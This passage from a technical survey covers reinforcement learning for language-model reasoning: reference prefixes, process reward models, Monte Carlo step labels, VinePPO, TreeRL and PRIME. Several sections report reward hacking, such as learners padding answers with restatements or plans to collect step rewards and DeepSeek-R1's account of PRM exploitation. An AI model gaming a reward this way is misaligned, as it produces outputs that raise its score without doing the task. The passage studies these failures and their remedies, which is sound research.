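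The learner could also move away from the method in the prefix. On one problem, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the learner's responses used it at first. Its use fell steadily during training, while an approach based on Dirichlet's theorem became more common, rising from under 2% of responses at the start.

Starting from a prefix also makes credit assignment easier, because only the tokens that the learner wrote receive credit for the final score. In the earlier example, where only one of 500 tokens matters, a prefix that supplies 400 of the others leaves 99 to add noise. Setlur and colleagues found that PrefixRL's updates had less variance than those of standard reinforcement learning. But all the tokens in a completion still share one advantage.

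The best prefix length depends on the learner, which still fails every time if the prefix is too short and has little left to learn if the prefix gives away most of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) therefore adjusts the length during training to suit the learner's performance. Another 2026 method, PICO, uses what *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) calls joint decoding. PICO reportedly beats other expert-guided methods in maths, general reasoning and agent tasks, with no teacher at inference.

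### Why reference prefixes can help despite LOLS

The LOLS analysis classifies every combination with reference roll-ins as inconsistent, because a learner trained only on a reference policy's prefixes may perform poorly on prefixes it generates itself. The analysis still applies to RLHF, but the conditions are different.

LOLS tries every possible action at every prefix and observes the loss of each, so it can find any improvement that a single change would bring. A language model samples only a few of an enormous number of possible responses, and if they all fail, there is no evidence of which choices were better. Prefixes from a poor distribution can then be more useful than prefixes from the right one, if some of the responses that continue them succeed.

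Reference roll-ins also restrict training less in these newer methods. In the LOLS comparison, the learner trained on one decision at each of the reference policy's prefixes. PPO++ and PrefixRL train on every token the learner writes after the reference prefix ends, including tokens that follow its own mistakes. They also train on responses that start from the bare prompt.

In one counterexample to reference roll-ins, the learner couldn't distinguish between two first actions. The theorems for DR-PO and PrefixRL exclude such cases by assuming that the value network can represent the true values. Real networks may not satisfy this assumption, so experiments are needed to test whether skills learned after a prefix carry over to the problem without a prefix.

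Setlur and colleagues tested this by training only on problems with prefixes. Accuracy improved first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, improving accuracy on the problems with no prefix took far more training.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used human-written solutions, which the learner would be very unlikely to produce. They chose 256 problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they considered several prefixes of the solution, took the shortest one that let the model succeed at least once, and instructed the model to build on it. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Every hard problem appeared in training both with and without its prefix, and the learner did the roll-out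 in both cases.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved without a prefix. The hard problems are the ones used in training, and HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training problems | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
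| Hard and 1,000 easy, with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Using prefixes of human solutions as roll-ins helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. Without the prefixes, the model kept improving on problems it could already solve and made little progress on the hard ones. Fine-tuning on the complete solutions worked much worse than reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone. The fine-tuned model solved 2.0% of those problems in one attempt, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 13.6%.

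Qu and colleagues think the skills a model learns with a prefix carry over to problems without one because reasoning models often return to earlier steps. A model that starts from a prefix may restate the problem or reconsider the first step, and so practise on text much like what it would write unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with a prefix but fewer without one.

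## What does the label on a reasoning step measure?

PrefixRL and POPE still give one advantage to everything the learner writes in an attempt. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step, usually a sentence or a line of working. It learns these scores from labelled steps. A label can record whether the reasoning so far is correct, or it can estimate the reasoning's value, which is how likely some policy is to reach the right answer from there. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies step rewards along these lines.

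In the maths problem with two first steps, A and B are both correct, but the learner succeeds more often after B (60% against 40%) and the reference policy more often after A. A step's value depends on who finishes the solution, but its correctness doesn't. A third possible first step, C, contains an arithmetic slip that the learner repairs in half its attempts. The learner therefore succeeds 50% of the time after C, more often than after A. Someone checking solutions for mistakes should still rank A above C, but a learner that can't get any better at finishing should prefer C.

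### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false or if reaching the correct solution would require undoing it. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistake and all later steps got "incorrect".

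This definition mixes the two meanings, correctness (whether a statement is false) and what can still happen (whether one would have to undo it). Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle also measures what can still happen, by counting the correct links that a parser can no longer make. But the annotators considered whether any continuation could succeed, not how often a particular policy would.

Uesato and colleagues discarded unreliable annotations and trained a PRM on the remaining 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. They compared it with an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on 96 solutions per problem to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end with the right answer.

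An ORM trained this way already estimates the learner's value at each prefix, although "outcome" in its name refers to where the labels come from. Every sampled solution supplies one completion for each of its prefixes, with a label of 1 or 0. If the learner writes A in many solutions, about 40% of the labels after A are 1, and a network trained on them with the usual cross-entropy loss moves towards a prediction of 0.4.

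Each system in the comparison generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or using a reward model. For each system, human raters then checked 200 solutions that reached the right answer. "Final answers only" means that the model was first prompted with five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
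|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, but more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. The ORM and the PRM differed by less than one percentage point on both measures, which is too little to interpret because the raters often disagreed. For the ORM, the rate of wrong steps was 0.6% if both raters had to find a mistake and 8.3% if one was enough. When Uesato and colleagues also used the reward models in reinforcement learning, 12.7% of final answers were wrong with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM.

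The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcomes it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. Outcomes are also partly unpredictable. After B, the best prediction is that the learner will succeed, and that prediction is wrong 40% of the time even though B is correct. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

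Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems. Labellers marked each step as good, neutral or bad and stopped at the first bad one. The researchers prioritised convincing solutions with wrong answers to make the best use of the labellers' time. People judged each step by reading it, so the labels measure correctness rather than how often the model would succeed from there.

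Lightman and colleagues then used reward models to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. The PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. GSM8K problems need fewer steps than MATH problems, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference.

### Labels from completions

Human labels are expensive, especially for difficult mathematics. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model that they call a completer. To label a step, the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that point, and a program checks each final answer. If $z_j$ is 1 when completion $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, the label is either

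$$\hat y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat y_{\text{hard}} = \max_j z_j.$$

The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does. If three of eight completions are right, for example, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Shao and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on hard labels because a language model can learn these as two extra words in its vocabulary, without any other change to the model. At test time, they gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

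The PRM chose a correct solution for 93.2% of GSM8K problems when given 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An ORM reached 91.8% and majority voting 88.0%. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 44.5%, 40.4% and 39.4%. The PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K on these problems, but this is weak evidence about label quality because the automatic dataset was four times larger and its solutions resembled the Llama model's more closely than PRM800K's did.

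### How the labels compare with SEARN's costs

SEARN's costs and Math-Shepherd's labels, which are known as Monte Carlo step labels, both come from completing a prefix under a stated policy. In SEARN this is the current policy $h$, and in Math-Shepherd it is the completer $\mu$. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and $a$ is now a whole reasoning step instead of a token, the averages are:

| Quantity | Average |
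|---|---|
| SEARN's cost | $\max_{a'}Q^h(s,a') - Q^h(s,a)$ |
| Soft label | $Q^\mu(s,a)$ |
| Hard label | $1-\bigl(1-Q^\mu(s,a)\bigr)^N$ |

A soft label is thus an estimate of a Q-value, or of one minus the cost-to-go if the loss is the error rate.

SEARN tries every possible action at a prefix, while Math-Shepherd labels only the steps in sampled solutions. A step can be almost any sentence, so trying every possible step is impossible. If a solution starts with step A, a label of 0.4 on A doesn't show that starting with step B would have led to success 60% of the time.

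A Math-Shepherd label reflects earlier steps and the difficulty of the problem as well as the step itself, because Math-Shepherd, unlike SEARN, doesn't compare each step with the best one available at the same prefix. If the next step after prefix A raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, and the next step after prefix B lowers it from 0.6 to 0.55, the harmful step gets the higher label. Subtracting the value before each step would give the advantages, $+0.1$ and $-0.05$.

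SEARN uses its costs to train the policy directly, whereas Math-Shepherd trains a separate network to predict the labels, much as Bahdanau and colleagues trained a critic to predict the values of words in a translation. The network can score a new solution without generating any completions. But the labels it learns from reflect how well a fixed completer performs, while SEARN measures new costs in every round as its policy changes.

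A completer can be a reference policy with privileged information, like SEARN's initial policy, which used the correct outputs. It completes a solution without being given the answer, but it may have trained on the same problem. When Shao and colleagues removed the test questions from a completer's training data, its labels matched their own much less closely. If a completer has trained on the problem, its labels will be too optimistic about what a learner could do on an unfamiliar one.

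### What eight completions can show

Let the learner be the completer in the maths problem. With eight completions, the soft label for A averages 0.4 and has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/8}\approx0.17.$$

The difference between B and A is 0.2, and its standard error is about 0.24. The two labels are in the wrong order about 14% of the time and equal another 14%. With about 48 completions after each step, the standard error falls to half the expected difference.

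The hard label for A is positive with probability $1-0.6^8$, or about 98%, although the learner fails from A 60% of the time. The probability is 99.9% for B and 99.6% for C, the step with the arithmetic slip. Hard labels therefore almost never distinguish A from B, or either from a wrong step that the learner often repairs.

More training data can average out the random errors in soft labels, but it can't correct the error in hard ones. If the PRM sees many similar solutions, its predictions approach 0.4 after A and 0.6 after B with soft labels, and 0.98 and 0.999 with hard labels.

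Yet Shao and colleagues found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on the two kinds of label when they used the PRMs to choose solutions. They suggest that the hard labels were already accurate enough. Choosing a solution may also depend mainly on spotting steps after which the completer almost never succeeds, where both labels are close to zero.

Accurate soft labels can be a disadvantage for checking whether a solution is correct. If a solution's score is its lowest step score, a flawless solution that starts with A scores at most 0.4, and one that starts with B can score 0.6. Hard labels put both close to 1, which is appropriate for checking correctness but discards the difference between A and B that matters for credit assignment.

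### Wrong steps followed by right answers

Wrong reasoning can still produce the right answer. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, someone uses six face masks a day, and the problem is to find how many he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers multiplied six by two because "there are 2 days in a day" and got 12, which is correct. A completer that continued from this step would probably also get 12, so both the soft and the hard label would be high.

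A completer may also notice a mistake and correct it. If it does so in 10% of its attempts after a certain wrong step, the hard label for that step is positive 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. More completions therefore make this label less accurate. Shao and colleagues saw this when they compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human judgements.

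Using few completions causes the opposite error. Suppose a step is correct but hard to continue from, so the completer succeeds only 10% of the time. With four completions, the step gets a negative hard label 66% of the time. No value of $N$ prevents both errors, because a correct step and a wrong one can have the same chance of success.

Hard labels seem to be less accurate on more difficult problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human labels from PRM800K and found accuracy between 61.0% and 66.5% for seven completers from the Qwen family. Among the general-purpose completers, accuracy rose little with size, from 61.0% at 7 and 14 billion parameters to 63.1% at 32 billion. A stronger completer fails less often after correct steps, but it can also recover from more wrong steps.

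### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step of a long solution takes many completions. OmegaPRM, a method that Liangchen Luo and colleagues at Google published in 2024, reduces the number by using binary search to find the first error. For a solution with 16 steps and a wrong final answer, it works like this:

1. Complete the solution several times from the end of step 8.
2. If any completion is right, assume that the first eight steps are sound and search steps 9 to 16. Otherwise, search steps 1 to 8.
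3. Repeat with the midpoint of the remaining steps until only one step is left.

The search takes four rounds of completions, whereas labelling all 16 steps would take 16 rounds. With eight completions per round, that is 32 completions instead of 128. OmegaPRM combines the search with a tree of partial solutions so it can reuse completions in later searches.

OmegaPRM searches for the point at which a correct output is no longer possible, the same event that triggers Collins and Roark's early update in parsing. Their parser can check this directly, but OmegaPRM infers it from a hard label, so a wrong label can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the first eight steps are correct but the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from there. There is then a 43% chance that all eight completions fail. If they do, the search moves to the first half of the solution and never returns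 to the second half, which contains the real error.

### How well do the trained models find errors?

ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked that step or confirmed that there was none. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty solutions in which the model identifies the first wrong step and the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts.

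Xie and colleagues report that, on the MATH part, Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 82.0% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 18.0% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 29.5. One would expect such a low detection rate if many wrong steps had positive labels in its training data.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), another group on the Qwen team, led by Zhenru Zhang, compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels and with a language model's judgements of each step. The group found that Monte Carlo labels generally produced worse PRMs than either alternative, so it kept only the training solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and the language model's judgements agreed.

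The same paper criticises the usual test of a PRM, which is how often it chooses a solution with the right answer. Some of those solutions contain wrong steps, so a PRM can do well on the test by accepting faulty reasoning. Many PRMs also gave their lowest score to the last step, which gives the final answer. This suggests they had learned to judge the answer more than the reasoning.

### Correcting the labels

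Xie and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of error from Monte Carlo labels. First, they use a language model to check whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled, and they count those that do as failures for that step. For example, if only three of eight completions reach the right answer and all three correct the step, the hard label changes from 1 to 0. The label then measures whether the completer can succeed without undoing the step, which is close to what Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to judge.

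This filter can't help with correct steps after which the completer fails. To handle those, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels. Where its prediction differs from a label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the prediction. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the procedure with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

In one test solution, a model wrote that 481 is prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary hard labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the fully corrected version gave it 35.8. In another solution, the ordinary version gave a correct conversion from base 3 a score of 40.3, and the corrected version gave it 89.1.

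The table shows each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench and its accuracy in choosing a right answer from eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The accuracy figures are averages over four other sets of maths problems.

| PRM | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 71.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, filtered labels | 44.3 | 74.7% |
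| Xie and colleagues, filtered and revised labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Qwen team, completions and judge agree | 73.5 | 76.1% |

The corrections nearly doubled F1 but raised accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points. Without any PRM, majority voting among the same eight solutions was right 75.8% of the time, and taking the model's most likely answer was right 72.7% of the time. Choosing with the uncorrected PRM was therefore less accurate than taking the most likely answer. Better detection of wrong steps helped, but on this test it brought almost no benefit over majority voting. The revision step is also risky because, if the PRM has learned a consistent error, its confident predictions will spread that error to labels that were right.

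*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addressed random noise by varying the number of completions per prefix. It starts with six and adds more, up to 32, where the estimate remains uncertain. On average it used about 20 when the chance of success was between 0.4 and 0.6, and about seven when it was below 0.2 or above 0.8. Estimates near 0.5 need more completions for the same precision because the variance of a single completion is highest there. Twenty completions at a success rate of 0.5 and seven at 0.1 both give a standard error of about 0.11, whereas a fixed 16 would give standard errors of 0.125 and 0.075, respectively.

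The method also groups completions by length and by the probability the model gave them. It weights each group's success rate by the group's size, so the final label is the overall share of successes, and the groups only affect how long sampling continues. With 20 completions each, A and B in the maths problem would differ by about 1.3 standard errors, which is better than with eight but not enough to separate them reliably.

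Ma and colleagues trained a PRM on about 200,000 solutions labelled this way. It usually chose better solutions than four alternatives did, but some of its training problems came from MATH500, one of the tests. When it chose among complete solutions from a small Llama model on two olympiad-level tests, it scored 13.9% and 13.2%, compared with 12.3% and 12.8% for a related Qwen model trained on PRM800K. The two models learned from different solutions as well as different labels, so these small gains can't be credited to adaptive sampling alone.

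Completions are the main expense in all these methods. The solutions in Math-Shepherd's dataset have six or seven steps on average, so labelling 440,000 of them with eight completions per step takes more than 20 million completions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace the completions with a calculation from a language model's probabilities. If $x$ is the problem, $a$ the step, $y^*$ the right answer and $\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_M$ are wrong answers, the step's score is

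$$\log\frac{p(y^*\mid x,a)}{p(y^*\mid x)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde y_m\mid x,a)}{p(\tilde y_m\mid x)}.$$

Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of each wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.05. The score is $\log 2 + \log 2 \approx 1.39$. If the step doubled the probability of every answer, the score would be zero. Without the comparison with wrong answers, the resulting PRM did worse than chance at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones.

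This score measures how much a step changes the model's immediate guess at the answer, not correctness or the chance of eventual success. A necessary early step may hardly change that guess, and Lee and colleagues did find that the scores were noisy at the start of a solution, so they also tested a combined version that uses completions for the first step only.

Scoring steps this way took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than sampling eight completions for each step. A PRM trained on the scores reached an average F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for one trained on soft labels. The combined version reached 36.8 and still saved 70% of the time. The gain was largest on GSM8K, where F1 rose from 35.2 to 49.4 without completions. On MATH it rose only from 38.8 to 39.6. The F1 figures are somewhat optimistic for every method because Lee and colleagues chose the threshold for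 calling a step wrong separately on each test set to maximize F1.

Xie and colleagues treat any dependence on the completer as noise, since a step is right or wrong regardless of the completer. That is reasonable if the PRM is used to check solutions. For credit assignment, the dependence is useful. If a learner succeeds more often after B than after A, its training signal should distinguish the two steps even though both are correct. DuaShepherd, a reward model from 2025, scores correctness and the chance of success separately. According to Pan and colleagues, it performed better than a model that estimated only the chance of success, which suggests that neither label can fully replace the other.

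## Do step-level rewards improve reinforcement learning?

A PRM that is good at choosing between finished solutions can still be a poor source of rewards. Choosing leaves the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring steps more common, including steps that score well by mistake. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues put the early gains from using automatically labelled PRMs in reinforcement learning at only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards, and argued that those PRMs measured the wrong quantity.

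### Why a prefix's value is a poor reward

Suppose the reward after each step is the value of the learner's prefix. After B in the maths problem, the learner's chance of success is 0.6. If it then restates the problem, the chance is still 0.6, so it receives another 0.6. Ten restatements add 6 to its total reward, while the right answer adds only 1. If the reward is instead the change in value, a restatement adds nothing, and the rewards for the whole response add up to $R - V(x)$, as in potential-based shaping.

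Setlur and colleagues saw this kind of padding when they rewarded each step with the success rate of a separate, strong policy. The learner began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often got no further than a plan. When asked for the value of an expression that equals −12, it restated the question, wrote that it would plug in the numbers, and answered −2.

In their algorithm, a step's own value affected only that step's weight, so padding didn't accumulate rewards as in the example above. The choice between values and changes in value still matters because training samples only a few steps at a prefix. If it compared every possible step, the choice would make no difference, since the two differ only by a baseline. With values, a restatement gets a large positive weight whenever the learner writes one, because a strong policy can still solve the problem afterward. Subtracting the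 value before the step reduces that weight to about zero.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that advantages are safe rewards under any policy $\mu$. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected final reward of policy $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

$J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on the learner, so the policy that maximises the total advantage also maximises the final reward. Q-values provably lack this property, so maximising them can select a worse policy.

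### Progress under a prover

A safe reward isn't necessarily a useful one. If each step's weight includes the advantages of all later steps, they cancel to $R - V^\mu(s_t)$, which is the outcome reward with a different baseline. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit a step only with its own advantage under $\mu$, which they call the prover, and add this to the learner's Q-value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a).$$

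The final reward supplies an estimate of the first term. A trained network, the process advantage verifier (PAV), supplies the second.

Using the learner as its own prover doesn't help, because $A^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ differ only by a baseline and the average update would point in the same direction as without step rewards. A prover that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails gives every step an advantage close to zero.

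Setlur and colleagues recommend building a prover from the learner by sampling $K$ solutions and keeping the best. If answers are checked perfectly, the prover's success rate after a step is $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$, the same as the average hard label from $K$ completions. If the learner succeeds 2% of the time after one step and 4% after another, the difference grows to 7 percentage points with $K=4$ and 25 with $K=32$. For A and B, where the learner succeeds 40% and 60% of the time, the difference shrinks from 20 points to 10 with $K=4$ and almost vanishes with $K=32$. When they used PAVs to guide a small model's search for solutions, $K=4$ worked better than 2 or 32.

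Their theorem holds that an update helps more when the prover's advantages vary widely between the learner's possible steps, as long as they don't conflict too strongly with the learner's own advantages. The proof appears to contain a sign error. With a small learning rate $\gamma$, the update changes the probability of each step in proportion to $A^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$ minus its average. Multiplying this change by $A^\pi$ gives the expected improvement at a prefix:

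$$\gamma\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

In a single update, the prover affects the learner's success rate only through its agreement with the learner. If the learner fails after every possible step, its advantage $A^\pi$ is zero and no prover can raise the learner's success rate in that update. A prover can still lead the learner to prefixes from which it later learns to succeed.

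AggreVaTe relies on the same possibility when the reference policy completes the learner's prefixes. If the reference policy is the prover in the maths problem, its preference for A cancels the learner's preference for B at $\alpha=1$, as it does with equal weights in LOLS. Setlur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for their smaller model. With that value, A would score $-0.1$ and B $-0.9$, so training would move the learner to A, as AggreVaTe does, whether or not the learner could learn to finish from there. A best-of-$K$ prover avoids this conflict at first because it ranks steps in the same order as the learner it came from.

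AggreVaTe needs a reference policy worth matching, but a prover can be weaker than the learner because the learner is also rewarded for its own results. In the reinforcement learning experiments, fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters served as both learners and provers. The smaller model was the better prover for both learners, even though both learners outperformed it within a few updates.

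Training with PAVs raised accuracy on MATH by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone (more than 6 in the paper's abstract) and needed about a sixth of the training steps to reach the same accuracy. It also preserved variety in the model's attempts. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model solved fewer problems after outcome-only training than after supervised fine-tuning, but PAV training increased the number it solved.

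The sixfold saving doesn't include the computation used to produce labels. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues labelled over 300,000 prefixes using about 20 completions each, or about 6 million completions in total. The smaller model's entire training run used 320,000 responses (10,000 batches of 32). PAVs therefore save computation only if many training runs share the labels.

### Sampling values during training

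VinePPO tries to estimate the learner's own advantages more accurately. It replaces PPO's value network with the average success of nine completions sampled from the start of each reasoning step. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in that average from the start of the step to the start of the next. VinePPO doesn't train on these completions. On average, its update is the same as with the outcome reward, so any benefit must come from less noise or from removing the value network's errors.

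Kazemnejad and colleagues found large errors in the estimates from PPO's value network. They measured the true value of each step with 256 completions and checked how often an estimate came within 0.05 of it. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the proportion this accurate rose to only 65% during training for PPO's network, while it stayed between 70% and 90% for VinePPO. PPO's network also did little better than chance for most of training at identifying the best of five possible next steps. It still passed a standard check by explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in rewards. A network could do well on that check by recognising which problems are hard, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

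VinePPO's accuracy depends partly on how many steps have a nearly certain outcome. If the true chance of success is 0.5, nine completions can never give an estimate within 0.05 of it, because the closest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's errors at such prefixes are large but average out, whereas the value network's errors were systematic.

VinePPO and PPO used the same settings, which Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the value estimates unusually well. VinePPO reached higher accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K. Each of its training iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model, but it needed far fewer iterations. It matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the total time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller one. VinePPO also worked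 better with nine completions per step than with three or one, even for the same total time.

VinePPO also beat RLOO and GRPO when all methods trained on the same number of responses. But that comparison doesn't count the extra completions VinePPO generates, and the published timing curves compare only VinePPO and PPO.

### Branching responses

Tree-based methods train on the extra completions as well. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, used the following procedure:

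1. The learner writes six responses to a problem.
2. In each response, find the two tokens to which the learner gave the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end.
3. From each of these points, generate two new endings. This gives 30 complete responses in total.
4. Estimate the value of each segment between branching points as the share of correct answers among the responses that contain it.
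5. Reward the segment with its value minus the average for the whole problem, plus its value minus that of the preceding segment.

Suppose the average success rate is 0.5 and a segment lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8. The segment still gets a positive reward, $(0.8 - 0.5) + (0.8 - 0.9) = 0.2$. This error averages out because the first term is the segment's value minus a baseline. Other segments at the same point have an average value of 0.9, so their average reward is even larger.

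Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with training on 16 independent responses, which take about as many generated tokens as a tree of 30. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of mathematics and programming:

| Starting model | Before training | Independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

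TreeRL gained between 1.3 and 2.9 points, but it trained on almost twice as many responses per problem, so training took more compute even though generation took the same amount. The comparison also changes both the responses and how credit is assigned to them, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the step rewards.

### Updating an implicit process reward

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), gets token rewards from a second language model, $\pi_\phi$:

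$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This is the log-ratio that appears in DPO, but the training data are responses labeled correct or incorrect instead of preferences. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the token rewards add up to a high score for correct responses and a low score for incorrect ones. As in DPO, the labels determine only the total for each response, not how it is divided among the tokens.

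*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had already used such models to choose between solutions. They learned from 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding labels for individual steps did not improve them further. PRIME uses the rewards for reinforcement learning and keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on the learner's latest responses. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and subtracts a leave-one-out baseline, as RLOO does.

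The continual updates are meant to prevent exploitation. If the learner finds a phrase that scores well but leads to wrong answers, the next batch of outcomes trains $\pi_\phi$ to score it lower. Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME learned 2.5 times faster than training on outcomes alone and reached a 6.9% higher final result. PRIME requires running and training another language model, but it doesn't need step labels or extra completions.

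### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning model, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the learner raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates the training process.

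DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking responses and guiding searches, but thought their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation. Its explanation included no measurements.

These objections apply most strongly to PRMs that score steps for correctness. VinePPO instead measures how often completions from a given point succeed. It can cut a response anywhere, so it doesn't need a precise definition of a step, and it has no learned scorer to exploit. But generating the completions takes a lot of compute, which becomes a severe problem when a response runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

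### Exploiting step scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced much of the reward hacking to the usual practice of adding up step scores. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its scores to train three Qwen models. When they credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed almost immediately.

In one of their examples, a solution began with three planning steps, which scored well, and continued with faulty calculations. Suppose each planning step scores $+1$ and the faulty calculation scores $-0.5$. Adding the scores from each step to the end gives 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and $-0.5$, so training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. Stopping after the plan would raise the total from 2.5 to 3. Cheng and colleagues' learner did begin to plan without solving the problem.

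Rewarding each sentence for correctness has the same flaw as rewarding a prefix for its value. Correctness scores aren't changes in a potential, so they don't cancel when summed, and each additional correct sentence increases the total reward.

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, PURE, makes the lowest step score the score of the whole response, as Math-Shepherd does when choosing between solutions. Every step up to and including the worst one gets this minimum as its return, and later steps get zero. In the example, all four steps get $-0.5$. To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

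$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\,r_i.$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score, and adding up the new scores gives the minimum.

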